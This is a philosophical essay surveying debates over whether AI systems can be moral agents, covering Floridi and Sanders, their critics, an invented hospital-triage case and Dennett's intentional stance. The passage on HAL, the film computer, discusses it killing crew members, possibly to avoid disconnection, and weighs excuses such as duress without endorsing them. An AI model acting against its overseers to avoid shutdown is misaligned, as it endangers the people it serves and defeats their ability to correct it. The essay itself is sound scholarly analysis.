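The proposal changes the 2004 view more than its vocabulary suggests. In the earlier theory, a source without the right intentional states is accountable but not responsible, and nobody should praise or blame it. In 2016, an agent is "morally answerable", which Floridi explains as open to praise or blame, simply by being a causal source. The agents in the network need only meet much the same three conditions as before, and he says some artificial agents do. Taken literally, this makes a suitable program fully responsible by default, although he had called blaming one ridiculous. Reading "responsibility" in 2016 as a new name for accountability, with practical consequences attached, reduces the conflict but does not explain why the source is now open to blame.

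The new proposal partly answers Fritz and colleagues where human beings are concerned. If a distributed action does harm, designers, managers and users can't avoid responsibility by blaming the program, because all of them are responsible from the start. The proposal adds much less for programs. Floridi expects responsibility to improve behaviour through laws, incentives, social pressure and common knowledge of the rule. A cyclist who knows about the fine can drop back when a third rider arrives, but a program with no mental states cannot know that it will share the blame, so somebody still has to modify it or switch it off.

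## The view that a moral agent must have a mind

Philosophers who reject mind-less morality mostly agree with Floridi and Sanders that programs can do harm and that it makes no sense to blame them, but they object to calling such programs moral agents. On the standard account, a moral agent must have moral duties and be able to act, and acting requires mental states such as beliefs and intentions. Some philosophers also require consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the agent. This is an additional requirement because a belief need not feel like anything.

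### Acts and duties

Himma's 2009 paper *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* defined agents as intentional beings that perform acts. People and dogs qualify, and a computer could too, because the definition covers manufactured agents as well as living ones. A tree that grows leaves is not performing an act. We usually explain an act by the agent's mental states. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri give the example of someone who drinks a glass of milk because she believes it will quench her thirst. A hiccup, by contrast, has a cause but is not done for a reason.

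For Himma, a moral agent must also have duties, and others may judge its behaviour by them. This takes two capacities. One is free choice, which B lacks if A injects B with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into four abilities:

- understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible"
- grasping basic principles, such as the principle that it is wrong to harm people intentionally when they have done nothing to warrant it
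- noticing which facts make a principle relevant, for instance that someone is pointing a loaded gun at another person's head
- applying the principle correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to somebody

Himma argues that all of this presupposes consciousness, even though none of it mentions consciousness. He says it is rational to praise or punish only beings that can have feelings such as pride and shame. He doesn't rule out artificial moral agents on principle, but he thinks whether there can be any depends on whether machines can be conscious.

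Himma holds that a moral agent must be able to deliberate about reasons, as well as have a conscious mind. Floridi counts a search-and-rescue dog as a moral agent because it is the source of a good action. Himma would call the dog an agent but not a moral agent, because it cannot deliberate about reasons.

Floridi and Sanders have an answer to the claim about agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out the standard view, on which mental states cause actions, but adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem able to show genuine agency. The claim about duties is harder for them to answer. Himma presents the link between moral agency and duties as comparatively uncontroversial and quotes two philosophical encyclopedias in support. Those encyclopedias can show how philosophers use the term, but Floridi and Sanders want to change that usage. They also agree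 that nobody should censure a program, so the argument from pride and shame counts against their view only if a moral agent must be open to censure, which they deny.

Even if the rules of a professional code could apply to software, as Floridi suggested, it is unclear what it would mean to say that the program, rather than its makers, ought to avoid harm.

### Intending to act

Even a computer with beliefs and desires might lack something that an agent needs. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, listed five conditions that behaviour has to meet before it counts as an action open to moral evaluation:

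1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, including an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes this outward event.
4. The event has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

According to Johnson, computers easily meet the last four conditions. A change inside a computer can, for example, send a signal that turns off a life-support machine. But they fail the first, because they have no intendings to act. To explain what an intending adds, Johnson imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary and both have a gun within reach. John shoots at her and Jack does not. Johnson says the difference is that John formed an intention to shoot, and that this intention came from John's freedom.

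Floridi answers the objection from freedom by arguing that artificial agents are non-deterministic, as people are. Johnson replies to arguments of this kind that nobody can know whether a computer's non-determinism resembles the human kind in the morally relevant respect, which she admits is mysterious. That is a good reason not to treat randomness as freedom, but it does not support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because nobody can know that the two kinds differ in that respect without being able to compare them.

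Johnson does not think that computers are morally neutral. Their designers intentionally make them "poised" to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and users then set them going. She gives the example of a landmine killing a child many years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Treating the explosion as a natural event, like a lightning strike, would therefore be a mistake. The designer, the device and the user act together, and Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover all three.

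A landmine cannot learn, so Floridi and Sanders would not call it an agent anyway. Johnson's other example is closer to what they would call an agent. A program searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns which methods work best on which kinds of machine. Eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it does this. Johnson thinks the learning makes no moral difference, because the program still learns in the way its designer programmed it to. In Johnson's view, the designer and the user are simply taking a risk with something they may not fully understand.

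Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, gives more weight to the designers' inability to predict what a system will do. The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat some of the world's best Go players, could not foresee its every move, and Misselhorn thinks it therefore makes sense to call such a system an artificial agent. Unpredictability alone is a weak test, since nobody can predict the roll of a die either. Misselhorn also requires some autonomy and intelligence, and expects a moral agent to act from moral reasons.

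Floridi and Sanders have a better reply to Johnson. When she says that the program learns as its designer programmed it to learn, she describes it at a level of abstraction where the observer can read the code. They agree that the program is not an agent at that level, for the same reason that Menace stops being one when its boxes are open. The same program can be an agent at a level that hides the code.

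Johnson reads Floridi and Sanders as saying that any level of abstraction may be useful for some purpose, but she argues that a level is irrelevant to moral agency if it leaves out the program's designers and users. She later developed this objection with Miller. She seems right about the worm, because an account of the infections that leaves out the person who released it leaves out the most important fact. Her objection is weaker when everyone who made or used a program took reasonable care.

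### Meaning and feeling

Stahl's *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, published in the same volume of *Minds and Machines* as Floridi and Sanders's 2004 paper, argues that computers do not understand enough to act morally. Stahl quotes an early statement of their thesis and starts from the common description of computers as information processors. To act morally, people need information about the facts and about how to evaluate them. If moral statements can be true or false, a computer might seem able to act morally too, because it would only have to match the facts of a case to the right rule.

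Stahl thinks this misunderstands what information is. Textbooks define it as data with meaning. Any real situation has endlessly many features, so somebody has to pick out the relevant ones before there are data to process. Many of these features also mean nothing outside a shared way of life. An altar or a crown is useful only to people who know what it stands for. According to Stahl, the computers of his day did not capture the meaning of the data they processed, and to do so they would need, among other things, to exist physically in the world.

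He expected this to cause them trouble in the Moral Turing Test, which Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. In this test, people discuss morality with a machine and a human, and the machine counts as a moral agent if they cannot identify it more often than chance.

Floridi and Sanders can reply that a filter that blocks a letter from a hospital harms its user whether or not it understands the letter. Stahl's argument concerns moral reasoning, which their theory does not require. The test also creates a difficulty for Stahl, because if a machine without a body passed, he would have to either accept that it grasped meaning or concede that conversation cannot show whether it did.

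Understanding may also depend on feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that give to charity or betray their friends without feeling pity or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in a limited way, because they do some of the same work as people and feel nothing. She argues that neither can be a moral agent, because a moral agent must be sentient, by which she means at least able to feel pleasure and pain.

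Véliz objects in particular to Floridi and Sanders's idea of autonomy. She argues that a tornado also acts without human help, so this kind of independence is not evidence of moral agency. The comparison is a little unfair, because Floridi and Sanders require interactivity and adaptability as well as autonomy, and a tornado does not adapt. Véliz says the autonomy that matters to morality is the ability to govern oneself in response to reasons.

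Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. Véliz says that the struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason. The robot has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like. She also describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on ads for payday loans. Such an algorithm can neither ask whether it is right to prey on vulnerable people nor quit.

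These examples do not prove that moral agency requires feeling. A full moral zombie behaves exactly like a person, so it could quit the same job and explain why. Véliz is more cautious about zombies than about algorithms. If a zombie stops stepping on someone's foot because she says it hurts, Véliz finds it unclear whether the zombie is responding to the reason she gave.

Her main argument is that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. She doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour. She adds that psychopaths can be highly intelligent but lack remorse and cannot appreciate morality. But psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, so their case suggests that moral agents need certain emotions, for which sentience may be necessary but is not enough.

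Véliz also considers the view that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. She doubts that a program could ever act like one reliably, because its rules only approximate morality. For example, a program with a rule against making anyone cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Floridi and Sanders do not need to defend this view, since a moral agent in their sense need not behave well.

They also didn't claim that machines can appreciate morality. But Véliz also rejects their distinction between accountability and responsibility. In her view, being a moral agent just means being responsible for one's moral actions. Stated this way, her claim assumes the definition in dispute. Her practical argument doesn't depend on that definition. Much like Fritz and colleagues, she argues that the label "moral agent" adds nothing and may help people escape blame.

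### Mental states without consciousness

Jen Semler rejects the requirement of consciousness in an Oxford doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that an entity without experiences could still act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.

The capacity to act does not depend on how an agent's beliefs and desires feel. Kaitlyn relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she brings her passport to Zurich, but holding that belief does not feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and her desire need not have any particular feeling either. The contents of an agent's mental states must be available to its memory and reasoning, but Semler points out that this would also be true of a philosophical zombie.

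If Semler is right, Himma and Véliz require too much of a moral agent. But Semler also considers Floridi and Sanders's criteria highly revisionary, and finds it difficult to see how something without any beliefs could have moral obligations.

Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also be responsible for what they do. This resembles Floridi and Sanders's distinction between accountability and responsibility, and gives them some support by allowing for wrongdoing without responsibility. But Semler requires mental states for both kinds of agent. The thesis concludes that the large language models and reinforcement learning systems of the time had no mental states and so were not agents. Floridi and Sanders could accept the distinction and deny that deontic agents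 need beliefs, but they would then have to explain how a system that has no idea what it is doing can do wrong rather than merely cause harm.

One can also accept their three conditions and still deny that artificial systems are moral agents. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as criteria for basic agency, but add that an agent must pursue goals of its own. On their account, a bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from harmful substances is an agent, but ChatGPT is not, because its objectives come from its designers and its training. Moral agency requires more than basic agency, so a bear that steals food from campers is an agent but does nothing morally wrong.

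Floridi and Sanders can reply that their definitions do not require a system to have goals, let alone goals from a particular source. A bacterium did not choose its goal of survival either. Formosa and colleagues could answer that the bacterium keeps itself alive by pursuing this goal, whereas a language model has nothing comparable at stake. That difference is real, but it has more to do with being alive than with meeting the three conditions.

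Another objection is that language models cannot learn from experience as they go along. A system that kept a record of its failures and consulted it would overcome this limitation without acquiring a mind, at least at a level of abstraction that hid the record.

Formosa and colleagues leave open whether future machines could be limited moral agents without being conscious. Since they hold that a moral patient must be conscious, such machines would be agents but not patients, a combination that Floridi and Sanders set aside.

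In 2026, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri applied the standard account to mind-less morality. A program that helps with hiring or medical diagnosis may make important decisions, but in their view it only behaves and does not act, because it does not understand justice or harm. They warn that if everything that takes in data and reacts to it were a moral agent, the term would explain nothing. This overstates how many systems the theory counts as moral agents, since a system that only reacts lacks the autonomy and adaptability the theory requires.

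They also consider a defence Floridi could offer, that his critics start from a human-centred idea of agency and then complain that machines do not fit it. They reply that the connection between action and mind comes from analysing what an action is, not from prejudice in favour of humans. The standard account also excludes some humans, such as infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. This is a good answer to the charge of prejudice, but the analysis is modelled on the intentional actions of adults, so it cannot by itself prove that nothing else is an action.

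### Is the dispute about words?

Semler finds at least eight things that philosophers may mean by moral agency, including having obligations, being autonomous and being answerable to others. Behdadi and Munthe consider the whole debate conceptually confused and of little practical use. They would rather ask how far to include artificial entities in human practices where people normally assume there is a responsible agent.

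Semler's definition of a moral agent, "a genuine source of moral action", is almost the same as Floridi and Sanders's. But Semler holds that an action has to come from mental states, while Floridi and Sanders require only that it be able to cause moral good or evil.

One way to test whether the dispute is verbal is to stop using "moral agent" and say "source of morally relevant effects" instead. Everyone can agree that the e-mail filter is such a source and that it deserves no blame, so a good deal of the quarrel disappears. But an earthquake is a source of morally relevant effects too, and Floridi and Sanders do not want to count earthquakes. They would have to specify a source that is also interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and their opponents could then ask why these properties matter morally. Several disagreements remain:

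- **Whose effects are they?** Floridi and Sanders allow that harm may come from the program itself. Johnson attributes it to the designer, the program and the user together, so she would never let an inquiry stop at the program.
- **Does learning matter?** For Floridi and Sanders, the ability to learn can help turn a device into a moral agent. For Johnson, a program that learns to infect computers stands in the same relation to its designer and user as a landmine does.
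- **Can a program do wrong?** Floridi and Sanders call an agent evil if it violates a threshold that people have set. Himma and Semler think that wrongdoing also requires some grasp of moral reasons.
- **Does it matter who decides?** Semler's thesis argues that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even when their outputs are reliable, because mere behaviour then replaces moral action. A threshold function that measures only results would register no loss.
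- **Could a machine without feelings ever qualify?** Himma and Véliz say no, while Semler and Formosa and colleagues leave room for it. Here the critics of mind-less morality disagree with one another.

The disagreement about wrongdoing is the hardest for Floridi and Sanders. A nurse who ignores a patient's call for help has failed to do what she ought to have done. If a monitoring program fails to respond to the call, Floridi and Sanders can say that it has violated its threshold and that someone should repair it. Johnson and Véliz can say the same without calling the program a moral agent. For the label to mean more than that, Floridi and Sanders need to explain why the program itself ought to have responded, even though it cannot understand that anyone needs help.

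## Moral weight for machines without moral agency

People can take the harm that programs do seriously without calling any program a moral agent. Several works look for a way around the dispute over whether programs can be moral agents. One of them, *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), observes that both sides assume the question is whether a system has the properties that make something an agent. The alternatives start with how machines appear to people, the part machines play in a larger arrangement, or the practices in which people might include them. These approaches lead to different advice.

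### A patient sent home

Suppose an emergency department uses a triage program to estimate how urgently each patient needs care. The program advises a nurse that a woman with jaw and back pain can go home. The nurse agrees, and the woman has a heart attack that night. The program keeps learning from the hospital's records, which count a discharge as a success if the patient does not come back within a week. Patients who went to another hospital or died at home therefore counted as successes, and over several months the program came to treat their symptoms as harmless. Nobody intended this, and the nurse didn't know it had happened.

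The example is invented but plausible. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

Under mind-less morality, an investigator must first choose a level of abstraction. If she observes months of patient data and recommendations but not the code or the stored records, the program is interactive and adaptable. It is also autonomous if it revises its estimates overnight without new input. At this level it is a moral agent, accountable but not responsible for sending the woman home. Whether it is an evil agent depends on the tolerance people have set, which might be two missed emergencies per 1,000 patients. The remedy is to modify the program, disconnect it or delete it.

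This advice is incomplete, because retraining the program on the same records would repeat the mistake. The investigator needs to find out what the program learned from. But once her description includes the stored records, the program no longer counts as adaptable, and so no longer counts as an agent. She therefore can't explain what went wrong at the same level of abstraction at which she calls the program accountable.

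### Virtual moral agency

In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) wants to bring machines into moral discussion while keeping the common intuition that human beings have a special relation to morality. He thinks Floridi and Sanders give up that intuition by lowering the threshold for moral agency. But he rejects the requirement that moral agents have mental states, because nobody can check whether a machine, or even another person, has them.

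Coeckelbergh argues that, in practice, people hold one another responsible based on how others appear to them, without checking what is in their minds. A court reconstructs the crime and tries to imagine the positions of criminal and victim, but it has no direct access to the defendant's mind. He concludes that people may treat machines the same way. They should ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to a machine to the extent that it appears to have free will, reason and a grasp of morality.

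Like Coeckelbergh's account, Floridi's story of H and W relies on what an observer can see. But Coeckelbergh's observer looks for signs of a mind, which an e-mail filter does not show. Coeckelbergh also links agency to responsibility, since people who see something as a moral agent normally hold it responsible.

His objections to Floridi and Sanders are weaker than his positive proposal. He says their talk of systems is human-centred, because people decide what counts as a system. Floridi and Sanders could agree, since on their method people choose levels of abstraction for human purposes. He also says they assume full access to reality, but in terms of system states instead of mental states. This seems a misreading, because their method rules out describing a thing as it is in itself.

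Virtual responsibility calls for virtual blame and punishment, which require only that a machine appear to suffer. Coeckelbergh grants that punishing a robot might satisfy a wish for revenge without hurting anyone, but he sees little other benefit and thinks it could make society less humane.

He wrote in 2009 that existing robots did not appear to be moral agents, although earlier in the same paper he suggested that people perhaps already treated some advanced ones that way. Until a machine appears to be a moral agent, he would blame its users and designers for bad consequences and require them to show that they are not responsible. This rule applies if the triage program only puts a coloured label on the nurse's screen. The hospital and the developer then have to explain themselves, which is sensible because they, unlike the patient, can find out how the program learned.

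Suppose that the same program speaks to patients in a warm voice, tells the woman that it has thought carefully about her case, and later apologises. Its calculations haven't changed, but on Coeckelbergh's view it might now share the responsibility. A developer could then shift some of the blame onto the program by improving its voice. Coeckelbergh could reply that some impressions are more adequate than others, as they are in court. But investigators would judge whether the apology is adequate partly by what they know about how the program produces it, so appearance alone would not decide whether the program shares responsibility.

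The worry has some empirical support. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment in which participants ascribed fairly similar blame and mental states to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. In another experiment it cites, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI after a moral violation, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. So some machines may already pass the test of appearance, at least in written scenarios, and people who blame a machine do not automatically blame the humans behind it.

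*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for cases where people mistake something for a moral agent and so fail to notice a responsibility gap. It adds that design decisions that make this mistake more likely are moral acts. On that view, the developer should answer for giving the triage program its voice.

Coeckelbergh has since applied a relational approach to moral patients as well. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025), Gunkel and Coeckelbergh criticise theories that use properties such as rationality, sentience or species to decide who deserves moral consideration.

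### Moral factors

Brey judges a concept by its usefulness, which depends on whether it highlights something important without obscuring something else. He accepts that calling artefacts moral agents draws attention to their influence. But it also obscures the fact that people can reason with a driver, while they can only build, alter or remove an artefact such as a speed bump. He therefore keeps the term "moral agent" for beings that can deliberate about right and wrong, are expected to behave morally and are responsible for what they do.

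Anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour is a moral factor, and this includes people. Brey classifies factors in three ways:

- A factor is positive if it helps to uphold a given moral principle and negative if it works against it.
- It is intentional if someone meant it to have this effect, as with a speed bump, and accidental otherwise, as with a pothole that happens to slow cars down.
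- It is outcome-oriented if it contributes to a result, such as an unfair distribution of goods, and behaviour-oriented if it influences what someone does, as a seat-belt warning light does.

He uses the term "structural ethics" for the study of whole arrangements of people and things. It aims to explain how an arrangement produces good or bad results, evaluate the arrangement and recommend improvements. Individual ethics is still used alongside it to judge the people involved.

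The triage program was a negative factor in the woman's case, judged by the principle that a hospital should not turn away seriously ill people. It was also an accidental one, since nobody meant it to miss her. It influenced the nurse's behaviour and contributed to the outcome. The investigator would look for other factors, such as the rule that counted silence as recovery, pressure to free beds, and the lack of a follow-up call. She might recommend telephoning patients after discharge, recording what happened to them, and making it easier for nurses to overrule the program. This is better advice than only modifying or deleting the program, because it also deals with the records. Then she would ask which people should have noticed the problem.

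The drawback is that the category of moral factors is extremely broad. A pothole, a nurse and a learning program all belong to it, and none of Brey's three distinctions separates a program that changes after its release from one that stays the same. The hospital needs that distinction, because one inspection may be enough for a fixed program but not for one that keeps learning. It would be easy to add, though, since an investigator could call some factors adaptive without calling them agents.

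Brey offers little argument against Floridi and Sanders. Most of his arguments concern the more radical view, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, that even a speed bump can be a moral agent. His main objection to Floridi and Sanders is that philosophers have traditionally linked moral agency strongly to responsibility. Floridi and Sanders know this and want to change it. Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for a machine that could deliberate about morality but not bear responsibility. This is a small concession that "moral factor" is too coarse for the most advanced machines.

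### Which practices should include machines?

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, propose dropping the question of what a moral agent is, partly because the answer often makes no practical difference. Floridi argues that nobody can observe intentions directly. Behdadi and Munthe respond with a proposal by Johansson, who still requires moral agents to have mental states but would treat anything that shows the usual outward signs of mental states as if it had them. People could then treat a sufficiently humanlike machine as a moral agent without changing the concept.

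This works for a machine that behaves like a person, but less well for the e-mail filter. The filter meets Floridi's conditions but shows few signs of belief or desire, so the two theories still disagree about it.

According to Behdadi and Munthe, how far people should include a machine in practices of responsibility depends on the value of its task, the harm it might do and the wider effects on society. Inclusion can also come in degrees, as it does for children as they grow up.

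They do not discuss a triage case, but their approach would divide it into several decisions. One is whether the program may send patients home without a nurse's approval, and evidence on benefits and errors matters to that decision. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning Compared With Conventional Triage* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviews 27 studies and projects that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. If the two low estimates are paired, and the two high ones, that is three or four extra false alarms for each missed illness avoided. Many hospitals would accept that exchange, but the figures are projections under particular assumptions and do not show that a program should discharge patients on its own.

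Another decision is who should answer to the woman. *Meaningful Responsibilisation* proposes that doctors can, and perhaps should, assume responsibility for outcomes that AI causes, even if they are not responsible in the traditional sense. The justification is their expertise and existing obligations to patients. This arrangement gives the woman someone to deal with, which a verdict on the program does not. But it would be unfair to a doctor who had no power to overrule the program and no way to learn about the faulty records. Behdadi and Munthe point out that if the arrangement depends on somebody volunteering, a responsibility gap remains when nobody does. They mention enforcement by a state or regulator as an alternative.

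The main drawback of their approach is what they call the demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it. For example, if taking part in blame requires understanding why a mistake matters, some people with severe intellectual disabilities may not qualify. Loosening the rule to include everyone who belongs may let in some machines. The triage program may qualify, for instance, if changing one's behaviour after correction is enough.

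They also suggest that, as a precaution, it is better to wrongly treat something as a moral agent than to exclude a real one. This could backfire with the triage program, because the hospital might be glad to have the program share the blame.

Behdadi's later thesis, *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, defines moral agency as the competence to participate in moral responsibility practices. Deciding whether the triage program has this competence still requires answering the conceptual question of what a participant must be able to do. In another paper, according to an abstract on PhilPeople, Behdadi argues that there is some reason, which other reasons may outweigh, to ascribe a degree of moral agency to every moral patient. This would enlarge the class of moral agents in a different way from Floridi's argument, but it would include the triage program only if the program were itself a moral patient.

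### Is there still a reason to widen the class?

Floridi claims practical advantages for counting machines as moral agents. The alternatives deliver most of them:

| Claimed benefit | Virtual agency | Moral factors | Practice-based view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting harmful software without blaming it | yes, while it does not appear to be a moral agent | yes, by redesigning the arrangement | yes |
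| Not forcing blame onto a human | partly, since users and designers must clear themselves | yes, if the inquiry may find nobody at fault | yes, if people agree on such a practice |
| Understanding harm that emerges from many small actions | little help | yes | compatible, but supplies no method |

Virtual agency does worst, but moral factors and the practice-based view together cover the whole list. Floridi also claims that his theory makes ethics less human-centred and frees the development of artificial agents from a limiting traditional view. Coeckelbergh and Brey would not count a less human-centred ethics as a benefit, since they want to preserve what is special about people. Freer development is a doubtful benefit in a hospital, where having to find someone answerable may be a useful restraint.

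*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a more recent, practical argument about machines without owners. It notes that nothing technical prevents someone from setting up an AI to trade stocks through bank accounts the AI controls. If the AI causes harm and nobody can find a responsible person or company, the paper suggests sanctioning the AI itself. This is a good reason to make such systems subject to sanctions. But a court could freeze the accounts without deciding whether the AI is a moral agent, and Behdadi and Munthe's approach already allows people to include a machine in one practice and exclude it from others.

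The remaining reason concerns how to describe what happened. Behdadi and Munthe grant that Floridi and Sanders can treat troubling behaviour by an advanced machine as more than a misfortune or a technical error. That view is not needed in the triage case, where the hospital's misleading records already make the harm more than bad luck. But the program might have learned something harmful that nobody could have foreseen, even with sound records and reasonable care by everyone. Brey would then class the program as an accidental negative factor, along with oil spilled on a road by mistake, while Floridi and Sanders would say it did evil.

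Someone who finds Brey's description inadequate has a reason to widen the class of moral agents, though the hospital would take the same steps under either description. Behdadi and Munthe also point out a theoretical drawback to widening it. Many people think that whoever does wrong can deserve blame for it, and a definition that lets something do wrong even though nobody could ever blame it rules out their view without an argument.

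## Levels of abstraction and Dennett's intentional stance

For Floridi and Sanders, whether a program is an agent depends on how an observer describes it. More than 30 years earlier, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had taken a similar view of beliefs and desires, which Floridi and Sanders leave out of their definition of agency. He asked when it makes sense to explain what something does by what it believes and wants.

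### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. She can use any of three strategies, which he called stances:

- **Physical stance.** She works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but nobody could trace every current through a computer in practice. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a flooded machine will not work.
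- **Design stance.** She assumes that the machine works as its makers intended and follows its program step by step. Typists did something similar when they expected a bell near the end of each line.
- **Intentional stance.** She treats the machine as a rational player that has information about the board and wants to win. She works out the best move and predicts that the machine will make it.

Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict by following the code. The intentional stance is risky, because it fails whenever the program plays badly, but it was the only manageable way to predict the program's moves. The same person can change stances without contradiction, depending on whether she is playing the machine, redesigning it or repairing it. At the time, Dennett did not mind whether people called the computer's states beliefs or used a more cautious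 term, since the predictions would be the same. He also noted that the strategy works whether or not the machine counts as a moral agent.

Dennett (1981) later made a stronger claim in *True Believers*, that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. The predictions need not be exact. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are at all reasonable, and an opponent using the stance can concentrate on those.

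### Lecterns, Martians and real patterns

One objection to the intentional stance is that it makes everything a believer. A lectern stays where it is, so one could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything new, because we invented them to fit what we already knew, that it would not move.

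The opposite worry is that beliefs exist only for observers who aren't clever enough to do without them. Suppose some Martians can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body without considering what he wants. When he orders 500 shares by telephone, they foresee each movement of his fingers and vibration of his vocal cords. According to Dennett, they still miss something objective unless they see that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

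Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explained what kind of fact this is. A picture of 900 dots might have ten rows, each alternating ten black dots with ten white ones. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Each exception needs ten bits, enough to identify any one of 900 dots because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the list takes about 90 bits and the rule a few more. With enough errors, no description is shorter than the full list of dots, and the pattern has gone. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than a full list, whether or not anybody has found that description.

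One of Dennett's examples is a chess player inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. In principle, a configuration of about 10¹³ cells could work as a general-purpose computer and play chess. An observer could predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. Nothing in this world is hidden and one unchanging rule governs every cell, yet Dennett thinks the chess player's beliefs and desires are as real as any other useful pattern.

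This is nearly the reverse of Floridi's treatment of Menace, which he stops counting as an agent once its boxes are open. For Dennett, the shorter description is still there even when we can see every cell and know the rule.

### What it would take to blame HAL

Dennett (1997), in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, applied these ideas to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The essay, republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), begins with the legal requirement of *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Purposes and beliefs can satisfy this requirement without emotions, since courts do not excuse a murderer for feeling nothing.

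Deep Blue already had simple purposes and beliefs about chess. In Dennett's view, it also deserved the credit for winning the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov. Its designers did not find the winning moves, just as Kasparov's teachers did not win the match for him. But nothing Deep Blue could do on a chessboard would be a misdeed, and it would need much more before anyone could hold it fully responsible.

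Above all, it lacked higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs, desires about its own desires, and so on. It would also need some understanding of human life. HAL seems to have both. In the film, HAL says it has trouble putting certain stories about the mission out of its mind, which is a thought about its own thoughts.

Even then, HAL might have an excuse. It could be insane, or its training could have been a kind of brainwashing that left it unable to respond to reasons. It might also plead duress, because it may not have known that disconnection was reversible or may have thought the mission would fail without it. Dennett presents these defences without reaching a verdict.

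Dennett has no intermediate category for HAL like Floridi and Sanders's "accountable but not responsible". To decide whether HAL was to blame, he would have to find out what it believed and wanted.

Dennett's intentional stance is a problem for Floridi, who leaves intentions out of moral agency partly because nobody has privileged access to another mind. The stance requires no such access, since it ascribes intentions on the basis of behaviour and circumstances that anyone can observe. Even if one rejects Dennett's theory of belief, the stance shows that an analysis based on observation can include mental states.

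### Choosing observables and choosing a strategy

The two accounts differ on four points:

| | Floridi and Sanders | Dennett |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer chooses | a set of observables | a strategy for predicting behaviour |
| What justifies the ascription | the system is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at that level | treating the system as rational yields useful predictions |
| What the observer ascribes | agency, with no claim about a mind | beliefs, desires and rationality |
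| What does not depend on the observer | whether the system meets the conditions at the chosen level | how well the strategy works |

A level of abstraction determines what an observer records, while a stance determines how she predicts what will happen next. Two spectators can record the same chess moves at the same level, yet one may predict the next move from statistical regularities and the other by asking what a good player would do. Dennett pointed out that the design stance can be taken at several levels of abstraction. An engineer can treat a computer's smallest parts as strategy generators, multipliers or transistors. So an observer could easily use both methods together.

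Both accounts answer the objection that agency depends merely on the observer by saying that the observer is free to choose a stance or level of abstraction, but the result of that choice is objective. I find Dennett's answer stronger, because his Martians miss something if they never adopt the intentional stance. On Floridi's account, an engineer who reads a program's code must stop calling it an agent, unlike an ordinary user, even though she misses nothing the user can see.

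But the observer still has some choice on either account. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Both usually predict her behavior well, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones may still treat his mistake as one of the errors he had allowed for, much as Brown treats a wrong guess about what she would order for dinner. If both interpretations predict equally well in the long run, no deeper fact settles which one describes her real beliefs.

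### One chess program, two verdicts

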